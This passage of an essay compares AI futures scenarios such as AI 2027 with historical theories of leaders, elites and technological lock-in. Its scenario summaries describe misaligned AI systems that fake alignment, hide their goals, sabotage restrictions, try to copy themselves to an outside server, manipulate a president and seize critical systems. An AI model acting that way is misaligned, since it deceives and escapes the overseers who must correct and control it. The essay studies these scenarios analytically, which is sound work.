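| Arms race | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | The American and Chinese presidents, security agencies, the EU as a mediator |
| Take-off | Whether the AI systems were ever loyal to people | Company heads, the US President, then the AI systems |

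Most of the endings depend on a technical fact that nobody chooses, and none depends on a committee vote. Company heads and presidents still matter. In "Diplomacy", the head of the leading company takes his worries directly to the US President in a private meeting, and in 2031 a chief executive persuades a new President to loosen the limits on AI.

"Take-off" is the story closest to *AI 2027*. A small team inside the leading company suspects its AI is pretending to be aligned. Executives dismiss the concern, and a whistleblower becomes the target of a smear campaign. Later the President privately asks the chief executive to release the company's best model, and the model persuades him to agree.

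The same people wrote all five stories using the same method, yet investors and volunteers matter most in the stories where AI progresses slowly, and a chief executive and a president matter most where it progresses fast. The writers' jobs can't explain that difference, and the speed of progress they assumed in each story is a better explanation.

But the comparison is imperfect, because the Centre got advice from Kokotajlo and Lifland. It had excluded people with direct ties to industry from its group of 20 expert advisers, but not people who had left the industry. It also used the *AI 2027* team's estimates of the largest possible training runs. Some of the resemblance in "Take-off" may therefore come from the *AI 2027* team.

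GO-Science went further and wrote scenarios with no characters or named companies. Its team identified six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. The team scored them from 1 to 5 and wrote a scenario for each of five combinations of scores. The scenarios describe governments, firms, workers and AI systems only in general terms.

One of the GO-Science scenarios, also called "Take-Off", shares much of its material with *AI 2027*. The United States is racing China, and a misaligned AI hides its goals and sabotages work that might restrict it. A leaked memo even suggests that the AI tried to copy itself to an outside server. But no committee meets, and people dismiss the warnings because of the race and because the AI is good at deceiving them. The AI then gains control of critical systems. This is almost the same story as the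 race ending of *AI 2027*, told without a committee vote, so the vote owes more to the genre than to the situation.

GO-Science's scenarios leave out individuals but still concentrate power in a few organisations. GO-Science expects a few large firms to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. In its "Transformation Economy" scenario, two American companies supply the systems that most people use. In "Take-Off", a partnership between the US government and the leading companies directs millions of AI workers and decides who gets access to the best models.

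These scenarios leave out the British government as a decision-maker. GO-Science deliberately assumed no new British policy so that officials could test their own plans against each future. The scenarios are less neutral about who matters than they look, because they leave the choices to their readers. They are written for civil servants, just as *AI 2040* is written for Washington.

The Department of Health and Social Care's use of the scenarios is good evidence for standpoint theory, because people in a different workplace kept the genre but asked different questions. The department took three of the five scenarios, assumed that advanced AI would arrive, and asked how the health system would use it, whether Britain would build or buy it, and who would depend on whom. Its staff interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics, and considered patients, care and the workforce separately.

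In one ending of "Arms race", one of the Brussels stories, European auditors help keep the peace between America and China, and the EU becomes a third great power in AI. Europe has no such influence in *AI 2027*. Writers seem to give their own institutions larger roles, whether in San Francisco, London or Brussels.

Neither the writers' workplaces nor the genre explains why a few American companies and two governments dominate the fast scenario in all three sets. Industry may have somewhat influenced the British set too, since its outside experts included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. But people with different jobs wrote the three sets for different readers, using different methods, so their agreement is also some evidence that these companies and governments would dominate if AI advanced that quickly.

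## Individuals, elites and structures in explanations of history

If AI advanced very quickly, a few companies and two governments would probably dominate events. Who ran them might still not matter, because different people in the same jobs might do the same things. In *AI 2027*, two members of a committee determine whether humanity survives, which looks like the great-man theory of history. Historians and philosophers have argued about that theory for almost two centuries, and many have given weight to both individuals and impersonal forces.

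### Heroes and their critics

Thomas Carlyle, in *The Great Man Theory of History*, an extract from his 1840 lectures, called world history "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". He thought everything people had achieved began as a thought in the mind of somebody like Luther, Shakespeare or Napoleon. He answered the objection that the times produce the leaders they need by arguing that societies had often needed a leader, found none and gone to ruin. But he didn't explain every event this way, and according to Times Higher Education's *Masters or slaves of their time?*, he named hunger and oppression as the prime cause of the French Revolution.

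Herbert Spencer, one of the founders of sociology, answered in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that before a great man can remake his society, "his society must make him". James Watt could not have built his steam engine in a tribe that knew nothing of iron, and Shakespeare needed a language that many generations had developed.

The American philosopher William James attacked Spencer's view in a lecture that the Atlantic Monthly published in October 1880. He argued that when a boy kills a sparrow with a stone, one can trace its death back to the federal constitution or the structure of the Milky Way, but it would be foolish to leave out the boy for being too close to the event. James accepted that a society selects which unusual people succeed, much as a natural environment preserves some animals and destroys others, but denied that society produces them.

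A defender of *AI 2027* could use James's argument to say that whatever drove the committee, its members cast the votes. But the race with China is a much closer cause of their decision than the constitution is of the sparrow's death, because people in the room give it as their reason for carrying on.

In *War and Peace* (1869), Leo Tolstoy went further than Spencer. Historians blamed Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia on his ambition or his treatment of the Duke of Oldenburg. Tolstoy pointed out that the war also needed French corporals to sign on for a second term. If enough of them had refused, there would have been no army, so he counted a corporal's choice as much a cause as Napoleon's. He concluded that great men are only labels for events and that a king is "history's slave".

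In the epilogue to *War and Peace*, Tolstoy asked what historians mean when they say that a ruler has power. He answered that we remember the orders that matched what people were ready to do and forget the others. Napoleon, for example, spent years preparing to invade England but never did. OpenAI's directors also gave an order that people were not ready to follow when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and their decision lasted five days. Scenario writers can easily forget such orders, because every decision in a scenario takes effect unless the writer makes it fail.

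Tolstoy's comparison with the corporals has a weakness, though, because thousands of corporals would have had to refuse together to stop the invasion, while Napoleon could have called it off by himself.

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), tried to account for the influence of both individuals and social structure. During the Seven Years' War, Louis XV's mistress, Madame de Pompadour, protected an incompetent general called Soubise, and France lost its best colonies. Plekhanov accepted that her favouritism made defeat more likely, but argued that it could do so much damage because French society had no means of overruling her. He concluded that social structure determines whose character can affect events, since the king's weakness for women would have had no historical significance in his cook.

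Plekhanov thought individuals change particular features of events but not their general direction. He argued that if a bullet had killed Napoleon at the battle of Arcole, another ambitious general would have taken power, because the French middle class wanted a soldier to impose order. If that general had been more peaceful, he might have died in power and the Bourbon kings might never have returned, but France would have developed in much the same way.

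Plekhanov argued that people overrate Napoleon because, once he had the position, nobody else could show what they would have done with it. He called this an optical illusion. Among Napoleon's future commanders, Lannes was a dyer in 1789, Bessières a barber and Jourdan a pedlar. If the old order had survived, nobody would have guessed at their talent.

The same illusion may affect how people see the heads of AI companies, because the first company's success hides what its rivals would have done a few months later. If OpenBrain's chief executive resigned, DeepCent would still be two months behind. But Plekhanov's distinction between the features of events and their direction doesn't work for a story where almost everyone dies, because human survival is too important to count as a minor feature of a trend that continues either way.

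John Stuart Mill gave a reason to expect individuals to matter less over time. He thought the future of civilisation had several times depended on one person's character in ancient Greece, because it depended on preserving order in a single town or very small country, and he expected this never to happen again. A fast takeoff would be an exception, since the future would again depend on what happened in a few places. Someone can therefore think OpenBrain's committee matters without thinking that individuals usually matter much.

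Sidney Hook, in *The Hero in History* (1943), distinguished eventful people from event-making people. An eventful person changes history by being in the right position at the right time, like the boy in the legend who saves a Dutch town by putting his finger in a leaking dyke, which almost anybody could have done. An event-making person changes history through exceptional intelligence, will or character. The Spectator's 1945 review of the book gave the Emperor Constantine as an example of an eventful man, since his conversion had enormous consequences although he lacked a hero's vision.

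Hook's test case was Russia in 1917. He thought the February revolution was inevitable but the October revolution depended on Lenin. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin took a similar view in *The Role of Great Men in History*, a discussion that also involved Bertrand Russell. Berlin said that without Lenin everything in Russia from 1917 onwards would have looked different, though it was hard to name anyone responsible for the February revolution.

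### Elites with replaceable members

Elite theory and the great-man theory both hold that a few people have power, but elite theorists think that a small group rules whoever its members are. The Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca argued in the 1890s that every society has a class that rules and a class that obeys. He thought the rulers win because they are organised, while each member of the majority faces them alone.

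Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, looked for this pattern in Europe's socialist parties, where it should have been least likely. In *Political Parties* (1911) he found that permanent officials had taken control of even the German Social Democrats, who believed in equality. He argued that a big party needs full-time specialists, who then control its information, money and newspapers, and that most members are happy to leave the work to them. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

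The American sociologist C. Wright Mills applied a similar idea to the United States in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that the people at the top of the big corporations, the armed forces and the federal government had similar backgrounds, moved between one another's institutions and decided the largest questions, while Congress dealt with lesser ones. Their power came from the positions they held. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which includes both company leaders and officials, closely resembles the elite Mills described.

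Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained that theories of a ruling elite were almost impossible to disprove. If the visible leaders turned out not to rule, a theorist could always suppose that a hidden group ruled them. In "A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model" (1958), Dahl set three conditions for proving that an elite rules. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group. There must be a fair sample of important political decisions in which its preferences run counter to those of any other likely group. In those cases, its preferences must regularly prevail.

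Dahl also warned against confusing the ability to control decisions with actual control, since a group that could dominate by acting together may never agree. He later studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven and found that different people influenced each.

Nobody has yet shown that the leaders of AI companies meet Dahl's conditions. The six company leaders who signed the White House accord in 2026 are a well-defined group, but no researcher has collected a fair sample of decisions on which they wanted one thing and everyone else wanted another. The public cases are mixed. The companies got a purely voluntary accord, but OpenAI had to make 20 concessions to two state attorneys general.

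The conditions are easier to apply to *AI 2027* itself. In the race ending, the insiders prevail over the public twice, when the committee keeps using Agent-4 and when the President refuses China's offer, but two cases are a small sample. The committee also splits 6–4, so its members hardly share a preference that could prevail.

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl's method missed a second kind of power, which a group has when it can keep a question from ever coming up for decision. They imagined a university teacher who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects no one to support him. Someone who studied only the meeting's decisions would see no conflict. Bachrach and Baratz recommended first asking which values and procedures an institution takes for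 granted, who benefits from them and whose complaints they keep out.

Critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that nobody can observe a decision that was never made, but researchers can look for people with a grievance and find out what happened when they tried to raise it. In *AI 2027*, secrecy hides the safety researchers' concerns about Agent-4 until the memo leaks. On Bachrach and Baratz's view, the leak is as much a struggle over power as the committee's later vote. That vote covers only whether to keep using Agent-4, not whether OpenBrain should have built it or whether ten insiders are the right people to decide.

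This kind of power is hard to identify. Senior people at OpenAI may never have had to decide whether to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Someone may have preferred it that way, but ordinary confusion would produce the same result.

### What happens when leaders die

None of these writers could rerun history with a different leader. As a partial substitute, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 77 who died this way, they had enough data to study 57.

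For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies a good deal anyway, so they needed to know how much two such averages would normally differ. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of about 6 percentage points, so the difference between two five-year averages should have a variance of about 2 × 6² ÷ 5, or 14.4.

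Around the leaders' deaths, the variance was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. The old and new leaders both contribute to that excess. If their abilities are unrelated, each contributes about 2.25, the square root of which is 1.5. So a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than roughly five leaders in six, adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared.

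The result depended heavily on the political system. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, and the effects were particularly strong where no legislature or political party constrained the leader. Democratic leaders had no detectable effect. In Mozambique, one of the study's most dramatic cases, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

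Jones and Olken measured economic growth, so their result does not show whether democratic leaders matter in an emergency. They found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars were too rare in their sample for a firm conclusion. A later World Bank paper, *Leader Value Added*, adds that their method shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular leader.

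*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), by the same two economists, compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds is often a matter of luck. In November 1939, for instance, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Of the 298 attempts, 59 killed the leader. Countries whose autocrat was killed were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies than countries whose autocrat survived. The deaths of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions.

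These results are hard to reconcile with Tolstoy's view, since if leaders were only labels, replacing one shouldn't change growth or bring democracy. They fit Plekhanov's argument that society determines whose character can affect events, although the changes were larger than he might have expected. Jones and Olken thought their growth results were closest to the view of the sociologist Max Weber that charismatic leaders could matter where bureaucracy and tradition didn't restrain them.

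How a leader gets the job may matter too. In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, Mukunda argued that most organisations examine candidates so thoroughly that the finalists are almost interchangeable. Sometimes an outsider avoids this filtering and, if the constraints are weak, does something the likely alternatives would never have done. According to Big Think's *Can We Measure Presidents Like Baseball Players?*, Mukunda defines a leader's impact as this difference from the most likely alternative.

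Mukunda tested the theory on American presidents and told the radio station KAZU (2012) that 19 of the 40 he studied were unfiltered. He found at most three unfiltered British prime ministers since 1832. As he predicted, the unfiltered presidents were spread much more widely in historians' rankings than the filtered ones, with more of them near the top and the bottom. He argues that Neville Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister, followed much the same policy towards Germany as his likely replacements would have, while Winston Churchill, who was unfiltered, followed a different one.

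Forty presidents are a small sample, and historians may rank presidents partly by how dramatic their times were. Still, the theory suggests which people in the AI industry are most likely to make a difference. Zuckerberg and Musk founded their companies, so no board compared them with a dozen similar candidates, and their extra votes protect them from removal. Officials who rose through government departments are much more likely to resemble the other people who might have held their posts.

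### When choices count for more

The evidence so far suggests that individuals matter when constraints on them are weak. Political scientists call a period when constraints weaken temporarily a critical juncture. Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen's "The Study of Critical Junctures" (2007) defines it as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. Before a critical juncture, institutions and interests leave people little room to choose. Afterwards, the steps already taken narrow the later options, an effect called path dependence.

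"Relatively short" here means short compared with how long the effects last. Capoccia and Kelemen consider a juncture more critical the more it raises the likelihood that choices matter, and the longer its effects last relative to its own length. A juncture also concerns one institution at a time, so a crisis that transforms a country's constitution may leave its banks unchanged.

A period in which people had real alternatives counts as a critical juncture even if they went back to the old arrangement. The five days after Altman's dismissal could therefore have been one for OpenAI, even though he returned.

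A historian who calls a period a critical juncture has to show who was making the decisions, which options they seriously considered and what would probably have followed from the ones they rejected. Options that no one at the time could have chosen don't count. The idea of a critical juncture resembles Hook's view, as described in New World Encyclopedia's *Sidney Hook*, that an individual could decide a society's path when it stood at a crossroads.

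### The theory of history in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* fits this mixed view much better than Carlyle's. For most of the story, the race determines what people do. OpenBrain hurries because DeepCent is close behind, and China steals a model because it has fewer chips. Then, in October 2027, the committee briefly has a real choice. In the race ending, that opportunity is gone by the end of December, and the effects are permanent.

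Unlike Carlyle's heroes, the committee members also have no special gifts, and the two whose votes matter could be any two of the ten. In Hook's terms, they are "eventful", like the boy at the dyke. Agent-4, an AI, is the only character that changes history through exceptional ability, which makes it the story's only candidate for a great man.

Elite theory explains the setting of *AI 2027* well but not its two outcomes. A small unelected group rules in both endings until the AI systems take the initiative, and in the slowdown ending the group only gets bigger, which is consistent with Michels's theory. But if the members of an elite were interchangeable, their votes would change only when the pressures on them changed. Two votes differ between the endings, although the pressures are the same.

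*AI 2040* is closer to Carlyle, since its wise president resembles a great man who arrives when he is needed. But it is a recommendation, so it doesn't show what its writers think usually drives history.

Evidence that the committee's choice isn't really open would count against the mixed reading of *AI 2027*. The writers found the race ending more plausible, and no team in *Intelligence Rising* held back its most advanced AI over safety. If ten insiders in that position would almost always carry on, the story is purely structural, even though it includes a vote. Almost the only evidence that the choice is open is a single AI Futures game in which unusually competent and worried American leaders agreed to a pause.

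The reading would also fail if the result depended mostly on who was on the committee. A more cautious chief executive might have swayed several votes, which would make the story closer to Mukunda's theory. A writer could check this by changing only the committee's members and keeping the evidence and the race the same. If most changes reversed the vote, character would matter more than the scenario implies.

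The choice may also have been spread over years rather than confined to a short juncture. Investors, legislators and engineers may have made decisions in 2025 and 2026 that mattered as much as the October 2027 vote, which would then be only the most visible of many decisions.

The hardest problem is the lack of evidence. Historians can search minutes and letters to see whether people seriously considered an alternative, but no such records exist for the future. *AI 2027* invents both a moment when events could go either way and the evidence that they could, and a story with two endings needs such a moment anyway. The best available substitute for records is to see whether real company heads respond differently to the same pressure. The leaders of the five American frontier companies differ in their backgrounds, how much control they have and what they say about the danger, but all five companies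 are still in the race.

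## How technologies are steered without a single decider

If such different company heads are all running the same race, something besides them may be steering AI. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied why earlier technologies, from flour mills to nuclear missiles, developed as they did. They disagree about the cause, but in most of their accounts many people's actions shaped the technology, and one person's decision to stop would seldom have halted it.

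### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society. Its best-known slogan is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked how much of this is true.

Heilbroner thought steam-mills had to come after hand-mills. Building a steam engine requires knowing how steam behaves, casting large iron cylinders accurately, and having other industries that can supply the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam machine in antiquity, but a toy was much easier to make than an engine that could power a mill. Heilbroner also pointed out that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and that nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom.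 He admitted that this wasn't proof.

Heilbroner was more cautious about how machines affect society. A steam-mill needs workers who keep strict hours and managers to supervise them, but the Soviet Union had similar machines and no capitalists. Society also affects which inventions succeed. France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method caught on only in America, where labour was expensive and the government supported it. Heilbroner therefore settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, adds that the slogan misrepresents Marx, whose longer discussion in *Capital* describes how relations between owners and workers shaped the factory machines.

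Heilbroner also thought determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which markets and science were pushing technology forward and the public had only rudimentary means of controlling it. Technology would keep shaping society until that changed. On this view, an executive or president has little power over AI because the institutions needed to control it don't exist yet, though people could build them.

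### The momentum of electric power

The historian Thomas Hughes compared how Chicago, Berlin and London built their electricity supply in *Networks of Power* (1983). The physics was the same in all three cities, so politics can explain their very different results in a way that technological determinism can't. In Chicago, Samuel Insull bought up competitors and served a whole region from large, efficient power stations. In London, Parliament had favoured small local suppliers, and around the First World War dozens of them were using about ten different frequencies.

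Technical systems become much harder to redirect, though, as money, skills and organisations build up around them. Hughes called this technological momentum. Once a power system has grown, engineers have trained for it, banks have lent to it, universities teach it and factories have bought motors to suit it. People still make all the decisions, as Hughes insisted, but most of those who could change the system have a reason not to.

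His study of the German chemical industry shows how momentum can take a company in a direction nobody intended. During the First World War, BASF built enormous high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives. After the war its skilled engineers and expensive equipment were underused, so it looked for other products and settled on making petrol from coal. This synthetic petrol cost far more than ordinary petrol, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had by then joined, accepted a guaranteed price for it from the Nazi government.

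Momentum can also break. For decades, American carmakers built large cars that used a lot of fuel, but they changed course in the 1970s. The oil embargo of 1973 raised petrol prices, foreign companies won customers by selling smaller cars, and environmental campaigners won laws on pollution and fuel use. Hughes argued that the pressure fell on many parts of the system at once.

AI already has a good deal of momentum because companies have put so much money into chips and data centres. Hughes thought social explanations worked best for young systems and determinist ones for mature systems. Which kind of explanation suits AI therefore depends on whether it is still young, which is hard to judge while it is changing so quickly.

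### Bicycles and missiles

In a 1984 article, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to argue that engineering alone doesn't settle a design. The standard bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the pedals attached. Young men who raced liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women in long skirts could hardly use it, and older men were afraid of falling over the front. Pinch and Bijker said that these groups were in effect looking at different machines, one exciting and one unsafe.

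Manufacturers tried many ways to satisfy the dissatisfied groups, including tricycles, smaller front wheels and a chain to the back wheel. In 1888 John Dunlop introduced an air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre ridiculous, but they accepted it as a way to go faster once bicycles fitted with it began winning races. The low "safety" bicycle with air tyres became the normal bicycle between 1879 and 1898, without any inventor or official choosing it.

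The philosopher Langdon Winner objected that this method studies the groups that took part and can miss those that never got the chance to. With AI, ordinary users have some influence over chatbots because companies want their business, but Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has no users outside OpenBrain, so only the company's staff and executives and a few officials can argue about what it is for.

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is about the guidance of American nuclear missiles, a technology with a similarly small group of customers. The missiles became steadily more accurate for decades. After interviewing the people who designed and bought the guidance systems, MacKenzie rejected the common assumption that this was simply how missiles develop. The engineer Charles Stark Draper, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years persuading the armed forces that a missile could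 navigate using only instruments on board, which some physicists had doubted. The Air Force paid for extreme accuracy because it wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos. The Navy needed less accuracy at first because it mainly wanted missiles that would survive at sea and could hit cities. Airlines used related instruments but cared more about reliability and cost, and theirs developed in another direction.

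MacKenzie concluded that a technical trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because organisations invest in whatever they expect to improve. AI companies do larger training runs partly for this reason. But expectation can't fully explain the trend, since a larger run still has to produce a better model.

Draper's unusual persuasiveness mattered, but he succeeded because he found organisations that wanted what he offered. This fits Plekhanov's argument that individuals can influence events only as far as social conditions allow.

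### How a small early lead becomes permanent

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur used a simple model to show that one technology can win without anyone choosing the winner. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer A while half prefer B. Each must buy on arrival and keep that choice. The important assumption is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

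Suppose that a customer's own taste is worth 5 points and that each earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 points to its value.

| Customer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 5 + 2 × earlier buyers of A | 2 × earlier buyers of B |
| Prefers B | 2 × earlier buyers of A | 5 + 2 × earlier buyers of B |

The first customer happens to prefer A and buys it. The second prefers B and buys that. The next three prefer A, which leaves A with four buyers and B with one. The sixth customer prefers B, but B is now worth only 5 + 2 = 7 to this customer and A is worth 8, so the sixth customer buys A. That makes A more attractive still, and from then on everybody buys it, so the market has locked in.

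In this example, either technology wins for good as soon as it is three customers ahead, because 2 × 3 is more than 5. Until then, each new customer moves the lead one step up or down with equal probability. A's chance of winning is its current lead plus 3, divided by 6, which is 50% at the start, 67% with a lead of one and 83% with a lead of two. The contest takes nine customers on average, but a quarter of the time it ends after three because they all have the same taste.

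This is a simple case of path dependence. An observer who knew everybody's tastes could work out the odds but couldn't predict the winner. If people who prefer A had a stronger preference, worth 11 points, B would need a lead of six to win them over. A's chance of winning at the start would rise to 67%, but it could still lose. The web page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general conditions for lock-in when tastes and returns vary.

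The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each buyer adds 3 points to B but only 2 to A. If the first three customers prefer A, the next customer, who prefers B, gets 6 points from A and 5 from B, so the market still locks in to A. Although each customer picks the technology worth more to them at the time, after a hundred purchases A is worth only 200 or 205 points, depending on taste. B would have been worth 300 or 305 if all hundred customers had bought it.

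Governments find it hard to undo lock-in. Suppose that in the original example A is 50 buyers ahead and the government subsidises B. A subsidy below 95 points changes nobody's mind. One above 105 makes every new customer buy B, and if it lasts long enough B will take over the market. Customers follow their own tastes only between those figures, and then three similar customers in a row can tip the market again. Arthur called this a razor's edge. When A was only three buyers ahead, a subsidy of 2 points would have been enough to change some customers' minds.

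The model assumes that customers can't wait and that no company cuts its prices or campaigns for its product. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that sensible expectations about what other people will choose can make lock-in worse. The result also depends on returns continuing to increase. If both technologies stop improving with use, both can survive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources.

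AI has some increasing returns, since revenue pays for larger training runs and AI systems help build their successors. But customers can often switch chatbots easily, so AI may lock in to a general approach, such as very large models trained on enormous amounts of text, more firmly than to any single company. If it does, the leading company's decisions will matter less than decisions about the approach, many of which researchers and investors have already made.

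### The argument about typewriters

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) gives the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years rearranging the keys because the metal bars carrying the letters jammed when struck in quick succession. The gunmaker Remington began making his machine in 1873. It cost $125 and sold badly, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines.

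Rival typewriters soon avoided jamming in other ways, and some had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But touch typing began on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers bought the machines that typists could use, typists learned the layout that employers had, and retraining a typist cost more than changing a machine. By about 1905 the main rival manufacturers were offering QWERTY too. David argued that the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard, and cited wartime US Navy tests in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's 1932 layout paid for itself within ten days.

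Liebowitz and Margolis's 1990 reply, *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. It cited three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster on average, a much smaller gain than the Navy had reported. In their view, QWERTY is about as good as any alternative, so the market made no costly mistake.

More recently, Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, have questioned whether the layout was an accident. In their test, typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain on an early Remington would have made neighbouring bars strike one after the other only 146 times with the QWERTY layout, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's. Sholes and his partner James Densmore seem to have solved the jamming problem deliberately and very well. In 1872 Densmore was already writing that it was better for all the machines to be alike.

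This weakens QWERTY as an example of a market choosing badly more than it weakens the idea of lock-in. Typewriter bars disappeared long ago, but people still use the layout that prevented them from jamming. If Galbraith and Kay are right, the early choice mattered because two people made it carefully, before anyone else had much reason to care.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the practical difficulty of steering a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which worried most about the dust cars raised from untarred roads. It could have shaped the car industry easily, but nobody was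 thinking about traffic jams or a country built around driving.

Collingridge advised governments to deal with this by making choices they could reverse, keeping several options open and avoiding dependence on one system, so that mistakes would be easy to correct. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

Unlike with the car, people have been warning about AI for decades, but a warning is not the same as evidence strong enough to justify a major sacrifice. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is in an especially bad position, because it has only circumstantial evidence and slowing down already looks like a very large sacrifice. However, OpenBrain can still go back to Agent-3, an advantage Collingridge would have approved of.

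### Competition between countries

Many of these accounts leave room for different outcomes, yet over centuries nearly every society has ended up with guns, railways and electricity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He argued that close studies and long-run studies of technology can both be right. Groups do argue and choose, but over long periods military and economic competition removes or changes the societies that made uncompetitive choices, so the surviving ones look as though technology had determined their course.

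In the seventeenth century, for example, Japan's rulers restricted gun-making and kept most foreigners out, and for some two hundred years they could do so safely. In 1853 American warships arrived, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports part of this argument. It finds that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when competition between countries is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. Leaders make real decisions in this account, but competition explains most of what they decide. China's General Secretary in *AI 2027* behaves much as this account predicts.

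The argument also suggests that a determined leader should seek an enforceable agreement with rivals, which is the strategy of *AI 2040*. Stopping alone would only remove one competitor, while an agreement would weaken the pressure to compete.

### Is AI's course already fixed?

A strong form of determinism has returned in the debate about AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom. They think people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because the "tech tree", which shows how technologies depend on earlier ones, is "discovered, not forged".

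Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues use simultaneous invention as evidence. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

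They argue that societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as many did with nuclear power, or one whose benefits would take generations to appear, as with human cloning, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Nuclear weapons spread despite treaties, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They conclude that somebody will build AI that can replace workers completely, because it would be so much more productive than AI that merely helps them.

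This condition makes the theory harder to test, since anyone can explain a successful ban afterwards by saying the advantage wasn't large enough. Robert Dahl found the same weakness in theories of a ruling elite. The nuclear example is also mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. Diplomacy didn't abolish nuclear weapons, but it probably helped keep many countries from getting them.

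One reply on the forum LessWrong argues that a few people at a few moments have an enormous effect on history. It cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm, and Vasili Arkhipov, who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. Both are good examples of individuals mattering, but the two men were deciding whether to use weapons that already existed, and neither redirected a technology.

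The reply's other examples do concern the course of technology, but institutions and circumstances changed that course. China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but the type was far less useful for a script with thousands of characters. Public fear held back nuclear power after a Soviet accident, although the US Navy had run its own reactors safely for decades. So the reply shows that the same invention can lead to very different results, but not that small groups usually decide the outcome.

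A second reply, senyakk's *human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that societies can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits. Senyakk also warns against explaining history by the will of powerful individuals, and blames unequal ownership for most people's lack of influence. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism on the grounds that people can still develop some technologies ahead of others. Safety researchers often hope to do this by getting protective technologies ready before dangerous ones.

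Mechanize's founders concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and even a short delay could matter. In *AI 2027*, humanity's survival depends on a delay of some months, used to build an AI that people can trust. Two worlds could develop superintelligence in roughly the same decade and by roughly the same methods, and everyone could die in one of them but not the other. A theory about which technologies arrive, and in what order, explains very little of that difference.

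### What happens to somebody who tries to stop AI

The accounts make different predictions about a chief executive or a president who turns against the technology.

| Account | An executive who tries to stop | A president who tries to stop | When individual choices count most |
|---|---|---|---|
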